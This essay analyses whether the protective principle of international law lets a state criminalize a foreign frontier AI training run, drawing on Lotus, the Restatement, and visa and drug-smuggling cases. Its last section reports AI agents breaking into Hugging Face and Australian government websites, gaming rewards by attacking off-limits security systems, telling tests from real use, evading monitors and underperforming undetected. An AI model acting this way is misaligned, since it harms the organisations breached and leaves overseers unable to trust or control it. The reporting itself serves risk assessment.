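# Whether Catastrophic AI Risk Could Justify Jurisdiction Under the Protective Principle

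## The protective principle and the case of a foreign training run

The protective principle is a rule of customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a general practice and accept it as binding. It allows a state to apply its law to foreigners acting abroad when their conduct threatens the state's security or a limited class of other vital interests (often called "essential" or "fundamental" interests). Governments have long used it against spies, counterfeiters and people who lie to consuls. A newer question is whether a state may criminalize the training of a very capable AI model in another country if that training could bring disaster on that state. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, so any answer has to combine settled rules, disputed rules and considerable inference.

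### Prescribing, adjudicating and enforcing

The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), part of a handbook for judges, defines three kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's power to make its law apply to given people and conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its power to bring people or things before its courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel obedience or punish disobedience, for instance by arrest, search or seizure. Suppose a state makes it a crime to forge its passports anywhere in the world. The legislature prescribes when it passes the statute, a court adjudicates when it tries a forger, and the police enforce when they arrest the forger at the airport.

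The protective principle can give a state jurisdiction to prescribe law for conduct abroad, but not to enforce that law there. Enforcement "remains strictly territorial" (Opinio Juris, *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, 2018), so officers may not investigate or make arrests in another country without its consent. A state can therefore have a valid law against foreign conduct but no defendant to try under it.

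Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, points out that merely enacting such a law can still provoke protests from other governments, because it carries an implied threat of enforcement. Criminal courts also rarely apply another country's criminal law, so if a state has no power to prescribe for some conduct, its courts will usually have no basis for a trial even when the accused enters the country voluntarily.

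### The Lotus case and the need for a connection

The modern law starts with a shipping accident. On the night of 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The Turkish ship broke in two and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

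France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that permitted the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The twelve judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the 1927 judgment in Turkey's favour. The majority said that, without a permissive rule, a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State". But when a state applies its laws at home to foreign events, it has "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitions. The majority did not need this broad principle to decide the case, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish soil, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed at home.

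The judges also asked whether criminal law called for a stricter rule, given its "especial importance" to the individual. They did not explain the phrase. Resar (2025), in *Self-Protection in World Society*, explains it with later scholars' concerns that people may have no notice of a distant state's criminal law, no part in making it, and no protection from the state that imposes it. The British jurist J. L. Brierly, writing about the judgment in 1928, found it "intolerable" that every individual might be subject to the laws of every state at all times and in all places.

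It is doubtful how much of the "wide discretion" survives. Ryngaert (2023), in *International jurisdiction law*, finds that states do not really behave as the judgment suggests and in practice look for a recognised principle that permits them to legislate. Opinio Juris goes further and treats the law as having changed since 1927, so that a state now needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. This rule appears in section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States. The Restatements are published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, and are not binding, but courts cite them often. Oxman is more cautious and leaves open whether a state needs a permissive rule, but concludes that it must be able to identify a sufficient link either way.

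The disagreement affects who bears the burden of proof. Under the reading on which Turkey won, a country objecting to a foreign AI law would have to find a rule against it. Under the modern reading, the country that passed the law must show its connection to the training. The modern reading has better support in state practice, so a claim over foreign AI training based on *Lotus* alone would be weak. But the protective principle doesn't depend on *Lotus*. Even the stricter theory the judges described in 1927, under which criminal law stops at the border unless a special rule extends it, had an exception for crimes against public safety.

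### Five bases of jurisdiction

Lawyers usually look for the genuine connection in five recognised bases. The list goes back to a group of American scholars, sponsored by Harvard Law School, who compared the penal codes of dozens of countries and proposed a treaty. *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* (Dickinson, 1935) presented their draft with a long commentary. The draft never became a treaty, but it still influences the subject.

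| Basis | What gives the state its claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct happens in the state, or has substantial effects there | A murder in the state's capital |
| Nationality | The offender is a national of the state | A citizen commits treason while living abroad |
| Passive personality | The victim is a national of the state | Terrorists abroad kill the state's citizens |
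| Universality | The crime concerns all states, so no link is necessary | Piracy |
| Protection | The conduct threatens the state's security or another vital interest | A foreigner abroad counterfeits the state's currency |

States do not give these bases equal weight. Dickinson reported that every state regarded territory as fundamental and accepted nationality. Most states claimed protective jurisdiction, a few had misgivings, and writers generally ranked it as a supplement to the other bases. The reluctant states were mainly Britain and the United States, which rarely applied their security laws to foreigners abroad. Elsewhere the idea was old. Italian cities had statutes of this kind in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

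Protective jurisdiction is easy to confuse with effects jurisdiction, since both can reach a person who has never set foot in the country. Effects jurisdiction is a form of territorial jurisdiction. Section 409 of the Restatement (Fourth), reprinted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an open online casebook, recognises jurisdiction over conduct that "has a substantial effect" within the state's territory, so the harm must occur there. Protective jurisdiction exists even without direct territorial effects, as Ryngaert explains, but it covers a much narrower range of subjects.

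If a foreigner prints a thousand false passports of state A in state B, and B's police seize them all before anyone travels on one, A has felt no effect at home, yet the protective principle covers the forger. A may have effects jurisdiction over a foreign cartel that raises the price of vitamins in A, but the protective principle would not cover the cartel, because vitamin prices are not a matter of state security. The passport case is the more useful model for a future danger.

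### The texts

The Harvard draft divides the protective principle between two articles. Article 7 gives a state jurisdiction over crimes that a foreigner commits abroad "against the security, territorial integrity or political independence of that State". It exempts acts that foreigners committed in exercise of a liberty guaranteed by the law of the place where they acted. This exemption, the liberty proviso, matters a great deal for a company that trains a model with its own government's approval.

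Article 8 covers forging a state's seals, currency, instruments of credit, stamps, passports and public documents. It has no liberty proviso. Dickinson thought it hardly conceivable that any state would guarantee a freedom to counterfeit, and by 1935 many countries already punished forging foreign money as an ordinary crime.

Section 412 of the Restatement (Fourth), as reproduced in H2O's *Protective Principle*, recognises jurisdiction over what foreigners do abroad if their conduct is "directed against" the state's security or "a limited class" of other fundamental interests. It contains no liberty proviso. Its examples are espionage, some acts of terrorism, killing government officials, counterfeiting the state's money or seal, forging official documents, lying under oath to consuls, and conspiring to break immigration or customs laws.

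Two phrases in section 412 could decide an AI case. "Directed against" suggests that the conduct must in some sense be aimed at the state, not merely threaten it. Spying and forgery meet that test, but reckless conduct that endangers many countries at once fits the phrase less well. "Limited class" weighs against freely adding new interests, but grammatically it restricts only the "other" interests, not "the security of the state". A government worried about AI would therefore do better to base its claim on its security than to ask for a new interest to be added to the class.

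### Why states have this power

The principle exists because a state cannot leave its own survival to another state's police. In a classic statement of this reasoning, *Criminal Competence of States in Respect of Offences Committed Outside Their Territory* (1926), a report Brierly prepared for a League of Nations committee of experts, says that a state cannot "abandon to another the task of dealing with and punishing" acts that could injure its essential interests. Brierly's complaint about *Lotus* two years later is compatible with this view if the protective principle stays narrow, so that a state can prosecute a few grave acts wherever they are committed but applies the rest of its criminal law only within its territory.

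Dickinson supported the argument with evidence that most countries did little to punish plots on their soil against other governments. Some had only fragmentary laws, others punished such plots chiefly to keep themselves out of wars, and existing laws were poorly enforced. The commentary concludes that as long as the local state does too little, other countries must concede jurisdiction to the one "whose fundamental interests are threatened". None of the protective laws that the Harvard group surveyed required the act to be a crime where it happened, because that condition would have let the local state's inaction defeat the laws' purpose.

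That reasoning has force for AI, since a government that has approved a training run is not going to send its police to stop it. Resar notes that protective jurisdiction may be especially justified where the local state supports or even facilitates the threatening activity. But a permit also makes the intrusion worse, because the threatened state's law then overrides a decision the local state made after examining the activity, rather than filling a gap left by a country that never outlawed plots against its neighbour. The 1926 rationale explains why a threatened state would want jurisdiction in both situations, but it gives no obvious way to weigh the local state's decision against the threatened state's fear.

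### A frontier training run in another country

Engineers train an AI model by running an enormous calculation that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at least as capable as any yet built. Engineers often measure a run's size by its number of arithmetic operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 specialised chips about a month, if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

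The concern about a foreign training run is what the model could do during training or afterwards, since the computation itself harms nobody. The model might pursue aims its developers never intended and evade their attempts to stop it, which researchers call loss of control. People might misuse it, for example to design a biological weapon or attack power grids. Or it might give the host government such a large lead in weapons and cyber operations that rival states could no longer defend themselves. The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. A decisive military advantage would threaten the host's rivals, while a model beyond anyone's control would threaten the host as well.

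Now suppose that one country, the claiming state, makes it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without first obtaining a safety approval. A company in another country, the host state, goes ahead without one. It has no staff, owners, servers or customers in the claiming state, and its own government has given it permission. (The number is only for illustration. Operations are a rough guide to how capable or dangerous a model will be, and the legal problem would be the same at another threshold.)

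These facts are chosen to exclude the easier grounds for jurisdiction. Nothing happens on the claiming state's territory, and the company is not its national. Passive personality requires a victim, and so far there is none. Universality covers crimes such as piracy and genocide, not AI training. Jurisdiction over effects is the closest alternative, but section 409 covers conduct that "has" a substantial effect, and a model still in training has had none. The previous Restatement, as the American Society of International Law records, also covered conduct "intended to have" such an effect, but that would not help much here because the company intends no disaster. The claiming state could argue that the risk is itself an effect, perhaps because the state must spend money on defences, but on that theory almost any foreign danger would count. The effects rule would plainly apply if a catastrophe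 did follow, but a prosecution might then be of little use.

The remaining basis for jurisdiction is the protective principle. Training without approval is an odd fit for it, whatever the size of the threat, because the offence looks more like a breach of a licensing rule than like spying or forgery. This probably does not rule out the principle, since Ryngaert reports that most observers would extend it beyond criminal law to administrative rules that rest on national security. The claiming state would find it harder to show that the run threatens a vital interest, that it is an act against that state in particular, and that the state may fairly punish people who obeyed the law where they live. It is also unclear who, other than the claiming state itself, would decide whether it has shown these things.

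## How the principle spread from forged documents to drug smuggling

A government that wanted to prosecute someone over a foreign training run would need precedents, and American cases show how courts expanded the class of protected interests. The early cases concern acts that interfere with something only a government does, such as issuing money or visas. The later ones concern drug smuggling, which harms people throughout a society but usually isn't aimed at its government. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would probably resemble drug smuggling in this respect, so the argument for jurisdiction depends heavily on how well settled the drug cases are.

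### Counterfeiting and the 1929 convention

If a printer in state B makes false banknotes of state A, the injured party is A, which alone may issue that money and has to keep the public's trust in it. B's currency is unaffected, and people in B may never see the notes. The same is true of false passports, seals and stamps. Imitating A's official act is itself the wrong, so nobody has to estimate how much damage the forgery will do to society.

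Governments also agreed to punish counterfeiting that injured other states. On 20 April 1929, thirty-one delegations, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty at Geneva, whose text appears in the State Department's *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency*. Article 3 covers fraudulently making or altering currency, passing false money, bringing it into a country in order to pass it, and attempting any of these. It also covers making or obtaining tools "peculiarly adapted" to counterfeiting, so a person can commit an offence before any false note exists. Article 5 forbids governments to punish counterfeiting of foreign money more lightly than counterfeiting of their own, or to make equal treatment depend on reciprocity.

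Article 9 covers a foreigner who counterfeits abroad and is then found in a country that generally prosecutes offences committed abroad. That country should punish the counterfeiter as if the crime had happened on its own soil. But it only has to prosecute if another state has requested extradition and a reason unconnected with the offence prevents it from handing the person over. Under Article 17, joining the treaty does not affect a government's attitude on "the general question of criminal jurisdiction", so an advocate cannot cite the convention as proof that its parties accepted the protective principle.

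The treaty did address the problem behind the principle, that local police have little reason to care about another country's money. Once B has to punish forgers of A's notes as severely as forgers of its own, A has less need to apply its law in B. If A does prosecute, it punishes something B also forbids, which probably explains much of why protective jurisdiction over counterfeiters attracts so little opposition. No comparable treaty appears to exist for AI training.

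### Visa fraud and the rule that no effect is needed

Most American federal appeals courts cover a region called a circuit, and one circuit's rulings do not bind the others. In the 1960s, two of these courts upheld convictions for lying under oath to an American consul abroad to get a visa, but they gave different reasons.

The Ninth Circuit's *Rocha v. United States* (1961) concerned six foreign men who had entered sham marriages with American women to immigrate outside the quotas. Go-betweens recruited and paid the brides. The men made their false statements at American consulates in Mexico or elsewhere, and the authorities arrested them after they entered the United States. A 1955 New York decision, *United States v. Baker*, supported their argument that an American court could not try a foreigner for a crime committed abroad.

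The Ninth Circuit refused to follow *Baker*, writing that a state "must be able to protect itself from those who attack its sovereignty". The judges invoked the protective principle by name, but they also relied on the men's entry as a harmful effect inside the country, which is an argument for effects jurisdiction. They also imagined a case with no such effect, in which X swears a false affidavit to help Y immigrate and Y never comes. They saw no reason to treat a foreign X, once found in the United States, better than an American who had done the same. None of the six defendants was in that position.

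In *United States v. Pizzarusso* (1968), the Second Circuit distinguished the two bases for jurisdiction. Jean Pizzarusso, a Canadian citizen, applied for an immigrant visa at the American consulate in Montreal in March 1965. She falsely swore that she had lived only in London and Montreal since she was sixteen, had visited the United States only on short pleasure trips, and had never been arrested. She got the visa and entered the United States immediately, and officers took her into custody in New York about a year later. The trial court gave her a suspended one-year sentence and two years of probation.

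The appeals court held that her crime was complete when she lied in Montreal. The statute did not require entry, the indictment did not mention it, and it made no difference to jurisdiction. Under the protective principle, the court explained, every element of an offence can occur abroad, and the state needs only a "potentially adverse effect" on its security or governmental functions. The court thought the Ninth Circuit had confused this with effects jurisdiction. The function at stake was the government's screening of people who want to immigrate, and the court also called the lie an affront to American sovereignty. (The trial judge was the same one who had decided *Baker*, which the appeals court took as a sign of a changed mind.)

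The Second Circuit's *United States v. Khalje* (1981) is a clearer test of the rule than Pizzarusso's case, where the court arguably didn't need it because Pizzarusso had entered the country. Mohammad Khalje applied in Montreal for a visitor's visa under a false identity, and lied about the purpose and length of his trip. He argued that the United States had suffered no effect because he never received a visa. The court upheld his conviction because a potential effect on the control of immigration was enough.

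*Khalje* is the most useful of these precedents for a state worried about AI. The court found jurisdiction even though the deception failed, so a state does not have to wait until a model has done damage. But a false visa application leads to harm more directly than a training run does. A successful lie to an American official defeats the check that the official is there to carry out, whereas a training run leads to catastrophe only through the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet and later decisions about how to use it. The judges in the visa cases never had to decide how likely or how close a potential effect must be, so those cases give the claiming state no standard for risk.

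The Second Circuit's rule also came with a condition from the Restatement of 1965, which allowed protective jurisdiction only over conduct that states with reasonably developed legal systems generally recognise as a crime. Lying under oath easily meets that condition. Section 412 of the current Restatement omits the condition, but it reappears in the drug cases.

### Drugs on the high seas

A ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the law of the state whose flag it flies. By the late 1970s, this rule made it hard for American prosecutors to pursue drug smugglers. The Coast Guard would find foreign crews on foreign ships with tons of marijuana, and nobody could prove where the cargo was going. In the Southern District of Florida's *United States v. James-Robinson* (1981), the government argued that the protective principle let the United States arrest foreigners on stateless ships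 anywhere on the high seas, even with no sign that the drugs were meant for America.

Congress passed the Marijuana on the High Seas Act in 1980. Parts of it covered American ships, American citizens and cargoes intended for the United States. Another provision, which Congress based on the protective principle, covered foreigners on foreign ships when prosecutors could not show an American destination. Courts in the visa cases had used the principle to explain why a completed attack on an American government function needed no further harm, but Congress used it to relieve prosecutors of proving that a particular cargo had any connection to the United States.

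Prosecutors today use the successor statute, the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act. The First Circuit has quoted the Act's description of trafficking at sea as a threat to the country's "security and societal well-being". Societal well-being is a far broader interest than the control of visas.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Romero-Galue* (1985) is an early appeal under the 1980 statute. In January 1984, a Coast Guard cutter found a shrimp boat, the *El Don*, motionless in the Yucatan Pass, hundreds of miles from the United States. It flew no flag and had no fishing gear rigged, and its hold contained more than four and a half tons of marijuana. The boat turned out to be Panamanian. The trial court dismissed the main charges because it thought the statute did not apply that far out to sea.

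The appeals court reversed. The statute let the United States and a foreign government agree to treat the waters around a particular ship as American "customs waters", and the court held that prosecutors should have a chance to prove that Panama had agreed. It added that the protective principle would have allowed the prosecution even without an agreement, and in a footnote it mentioned customs and public health as the interests involved. This remark was not necessary to the result, since the court sent the case back for trial on whether Panama had agreed.

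Later the same year, the Eleventh Circuit developed the remark into an argument in *United States v. Gonzalez* (1985). The Coast Guard had stopped the *Rosangel*, a Honduran vessel carrying 114 bales of marijuana and six foreign crew members, about 125 miles east of Fort Lauderdale. Officers telephoned the Honduran government, waited on the ship for an answer, and arrested the crew after Honduras said it had no objection. The crew argued that they had no fair warning, because American law covered them only once Honduras consented.

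The court answered that the statute gave clear notice and that consent was a courtesy to Honduras and did not exist to protect smugglers. It held that the protective principle requires no proof of "an actual or intended effect inside the United States". A state may forbid conduct that has a potentially adverse effect and that developed legal systems generally treat as a crime. The court found that drug distribution met both conditions, mainly because Congress had decided that it did and the crew did not dispute it.

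The court could cite Chief Justice Marshall's 1804 opinion in *Church v. Hubbart* and the Anti-Smuggling Act of 1935 as historical support. But both dealt with a state protecting its own trade or revenue laws. Marshall's case involved a colonial power's ban on foreign trade with its colonies, and the 1935 act dealt with liquor smugglers hovering off the American coast. Marshall also warned that other nations would resist if a state pushed the power too far. Neither source shows that a state may punish foreigners for carrying contraband to a third country.

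Judge Hatchett, who agreed with the result in *Gonzalez* only because precedent bound him, identified a tension in the majority's position. If the United States may prosecute smugglers on the strength of its own sovereignty, it makes little sense for a court to investigate whether a foreign government consented. He wrote that the court had to choose a theory of jurisdiction. It had not really done so, and because both Panama and Honduras apparently cooperated, neither case tested what would happen if the flag state refused. Even so, what began as an aside became circuit precedent, and a later Eleventh Circuit opinion described the court as having "held" that the principle provides a basis for applying the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act abroad.

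The First Circuit was slower to rely on the principle. Zagaris (1988), in *1st Circuit Upholds Marijuana Conviction in High Seas Search*, noted that the court had discussed the principle in detail in a marijuana case that year but had declined to rule on it. In *U.S. v. Cardales* (1999), the court held that prosecutors did not need to show a link between the smugglers and the United States. According to a later First Circuit opinion, it reasoned that the flag state had consented and that the prosecution was consistent with the protective principle.

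The First Circuit used the principle in a narrower dispute in *United States v. Vilches-Navarrete* (2008). The Coast Guard had stopped a Honduran-flagged cargo ship, the *Babouth*, fifty nautical miles west of Grenada. Agents searched it with Honduras's permission and later found about 950 kilograms of cocaine. The captain, a Chilean sentenced to 365 months, argued that a jury, not a judge, should have decided whether his ship was "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

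Judges Lynch and Howard, who formed the majority on this point, disagreed with him for three reasons. The third was that Congress could have left the jurisdiction requirement out of the statute, because the protective principle lets it punish crimes on the high seas without one. They quoted the statement in *Cardales* that Congress had determined that "all drug trafficking aboard vessels threatens our nation's security". They did not examine whether this was true of the *Babouth*'s cargo, or whether the principle would still have applied if Honduras had protested. So they gave the principle a very wide scope, but only as a supporting reason in an argument about juries.

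In December 1991 an American patrol found a 26-foot boat without a flag, name or number about sixty miles from St. Croix, carrying 282 kilograms of cocaine. The crew claimed to be Colombian, but Colombia denied that the boat was on its register, which left the boat stateless. In *United States v. Martinez-Hidalgo* (1993), the Third Circuit held that prosecutors need not prove any link to the United States. It relied on the statute's plain words, on Congress's power to override international law, and on the fact that law-abiding nations everywhere condemn drug trafficking. It never mentioned the protective principle, so it would be a mistake to cite the case as another step in the principle's spread.

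If anything, *Martinez-Hidalgo* counts against a broad protective principle. In 1986 the same court had required proof that smugglers intended an effect in the United States, because it understood international law to require this. In 1993 it said that a new statute had displaced the requirement in American courts, but not that it had misread international law. The statute would not bind a foreign government, which could still object. The judges also asked who would prosecute these smugglers if the United States could not. That is a good question about a stateless boat, but when the conduct takes place inside another country, that country can prosecute. The judges added that the Constitution might prevent Congress from punishing conduct that was "generally lawful throughout the world" if the law required no link to the United States.

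### The dispute over a link to the United States

The Ninth Circuit has taken the opposite view. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), it held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a "sufficient nexus" (link) between a defendant and the United States, so that a prosecution would not be arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. It applies this requirement to ships registered abroad. The requirement is a rule of American constitutional law, but it addresses the same concern as the genuine connection that international law requires.

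American prosecutors have usually combined several arguments for jurisdiction. The U.S. government (2020) argued in an appeal brief about a Coast Guard boarding that due process was satisfied because the flag state had consented by treaty, and that applying American law with that consent complied with the protective principle. Combining arguments is a sensible way to win a case, but it means courts rarely have to decide whether the principle would be enough by itself.

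Some First Circuit judges had doubts. Judge Torruella had relied on the protective principle in a 2002 concurrence, but in *Vilches-Navarrete* he declined to reach the constitutional question that Lynch and Howard used the principle to answer. In 2019, the First Circuit cited one of his partial dissents as authority against its own line of drug cases. Two defendants in that case argued that the government had wrongly treated their boat as stateless. The panel replied that the circuit's precedents on the protective principle allowed the prosecution even of foreigners on foreign vessels, and that only the full court could reconsider those precedents.

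After the defendants asked for a rehearing, the First Circuit panel withdrew that opinion and issued a replacement in 2022. The First Circuit later vacated the replacement too, according to *United States v. Cuevas-Almonte* (2024), a decision of the District Court of the Virgin Islands. Carlos Cuevas-Almonte had based a challenge to the Act on the 2022 decision and had to tell the district court whether any of his argument survived. Neither panel opinion can therefore settle whether drug smuggling belongs in the protected class.

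In 2025, the Eleventh Circuit upheld further convictions under the Act in *United States v. Canario-Vilomar* and held that international law does not limit Congress's power to punish felonies on the high seas. The ruling helps prosecutors in American courts, but it makes the convictions weaker evidence of what international law allows. Resar treats drug trafficking as an example of "jurisdiction creep", the principle's gradual expansion from espionage to drugs and even political speech. She argues that the state's essential interests are the principle's only limit, so a government that defines those interests more broadly automatically extends the reach of its own law.

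Courts were still hearing cases about Coast Guard boardings in January 2026, when the District Court of the Virgin Islands dealt with the boarding of a fast boat in *United States v. Orr* (2026). Appeals from that court go to the Third Circuit, so under *Martinez-Hidalgo* a smuggler tried there under the Act cannot avoid conviction by showing that the drugs were not bound for the United States. The Ninth Circuit's rule might allow that defense for a smuggler from a foreign-registered ship tried in California.

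### Terrorism, attacks on officials and bribery

Other crimes added to the class are much closer to the original ones. The American Society of International Law cites a 1984 case in which an American court upheld the conviction of a foreigner who had tried to murder American drug agents abroad. It also cites *United States v. Yousef* (2003), in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of men who had plotted to blow up American airliners over the Pacific. Passengers would have been the victims, but the plotters wanted to change American foreign policy, so in an important sense the government was their target.

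In *United States v. Campbell* (2011), a federal court in Washington extended the protective principle to corruption. It allowed the prosecution of an Australian working in Afghanistan who had allegedly sought a bribe from a subcontractor on a project funded by the American government. Such a bribe is very different from espionage and threatens nobody's survival, but it corrupts a government programme, so it resembles visa fraud more than drug smuggling.

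The American Law Institute has accepted some of this growth. Section 412, *Jurisdiction Based on the Protective Principle*, adds certain acts of terrorism and the murder of government officials to the 1987 Restatement's examples, as the American Society of International Law lists them. Drug trafficking appears in neither list, although the Institute published section 412 in 2018, thirty-three years after *Gonzalez*. Both lists give only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that drugs are outside the class. Smuggling drugs into the United States could also count as a customs conspiracy. But that category would not obviously cover a cargo on its way to another country, which is the case for which Congress wanted the principle.

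### Two ways to apply the cases to AI

A lawyer for the AI company would say that the principle covers a closed class of offenses, all of them attacks on the functions of a state. Counterfeiters, visa applicants who lie, people who kill officials and people who take bribes from public projects all interfere with something a government does. The drug convictions can stand on other grounds, such as the flag state's consent, the ship's lack of a flag, or Congress's power to depart from international law. On this reading, a training run falls outside the class unless someone undertakes it to forge, spy or otherwise attack a government. The state claiming jurisdiction would then have to argue that the run directly threatens its security.

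A lawyer for the claiming state would answer that the class is open to any grave harm to society, citing drug smuggling as proof. Smugglers want money and have no quarrel with the American government, just as an AI developer may want only to build a better product. The drugs cause harm only later, through the choices of many other people. If a boatload of marijuana with no proven destination threatens a country's security and well-being, a model that could help someone start a pandemic seems a much stronger case. The language in *Gonzalez* and *Vilches-Navarrete* is broad enough to support this argument.

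The facts of the drug cases provide much weaker support for jurisdiction over the training run. Those cases arose on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, and concerned conduct that is criminal almost everywhere. Either the foreign government had consented or no government claimed the boat. The training run takes place on the host state's territory, with its permission and under its law. In *Gonzalez*, the Eleventh Circuit treated Honduras's consent as evidence that reasonable nations accepted the American claim. By the same logic, a host state's protest would be evidence that they do not. The drug cases were also decided by one country's courts, which cannot make customary international law by themselves.

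The open reading is therefore possible but poorly supported, and the claiming state would do better to rely on the visa cases. Those cases establish that a state may punish conduct abroad before it has caused any harm at home, and the courts did not rely on foreign consent in deciding them. The claiming state would still have to prove that the training endangers the state itself, and not only the well-being of its residents.

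## Whether a foreign training run threatens a vital interest

A government that claims a foreign training run threatens its vital interests has to show that the interest is vital and that the training puts it in enough danger. Showing that the interest is vital is easy, because the protective principle exists to defend a state's ability to keep its people alive and control its own territory. Almost all the difficulty is in showing enough danger, because well-informed people estimate the danger very differently.

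### Why training differs from counterfeiting

Training a model is usually harmless and often useful, whereas forging another country's banknotes always wrongs that country. None of the many frontier runs completed so far has caused a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, says that a mathematician at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, used an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If frontier training endangers other countries, it does so through a small chance of a very bad outcome, as a virology laboratory might.

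The 1929 counterfeiting convention could forbid tools "peculiarly adapted" to forgery because such tools have little other use. A frontier model has many uses, and the same ability to find flaws in a web browser can help an engineer fix them or a criminal exploit them. A state claiming jurisdiction therefore cannot treat every frontier training run as a threat by definition. It needs evidence of how likely a catastrophe is and how it would happen.

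### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, is the broadest survey of the evidence. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, more than 100 experts wrote it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, which would make it more credible in a dispute between states, where each side would distrust the other's intelligence assessments.

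The report is cautious about loss of control, which AI Governance Tracker's catalogue of its findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists as "uncertain". But the report also found that models were learning to tell safety tests from real use, which Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counts among its critical findings. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

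Events since February have made this route less speculative. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

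The incident closest to the legal problem happened in Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that in June its models entered Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents got into a Medicare data portal and that the breaches also affected a state crime-statistics bureau and a state health department. The agents did not reach individual medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were no "broader compromises" of the country's network. OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August and notified Medicare on 10 September.

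So a company in one country was developing a model, and the model intruded on another country's government before anyone had released it. The claiming state has to show a causal chain of this kind, though with a far worse ending. (Australia itself would hardly need the protective principle, since it could treat a break-in to computers on its soil as a territorial offence.)

Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a check. Mills writes that more capable models also get better at gaming the reward, and may bypass a safety restriction if cheating scores higher. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test for this behavior. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the same evaluation, in a simulated setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems, which were off limits,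 instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards on the public product, went after those systems in 56% of the tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

That is a large improvement, and other results are consistent with it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the company also found the new model harder to monitor. Its written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and it could underperform undetected when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors.

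OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most obedient model, on 3 September. On 28 September it said it would hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports her explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that it had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Good results for one model are therefore poor evidence about the next, which weakens a company's defence of a new training run if it relies on the safety of the last one.

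More than two dozen sources told Mills in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release, and that those models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and put no probability on a disaster, so their testimony would be of little use to a court. Still, the employees know the models best, and they doubt the models are safe despite having a financial reason to want them sold.

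None of this evidence shows that a model could cause a catastrophe. To kill a large part of a country's population, a model would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time, resist attempts to shut it down, and obtain a means of mass destruction. The 2026 incidents show models crossing boundaries to finish an assigned task, but they don't show these further steps.

### Misuse and military advantage

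The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI classifies a model as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it classified this way. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious, more recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built a complete attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

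OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged the safeguards sufficient, but it restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help from the model, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A determined attacker can try more than once, although OpenAI has further layers of monitoring beyond the refusals. It is less clear whether such attacks could threaten a state's survival. The International AI Safety Report considers the balance between attackers and defenders uncertain, and the same model can help a government repair its systems.

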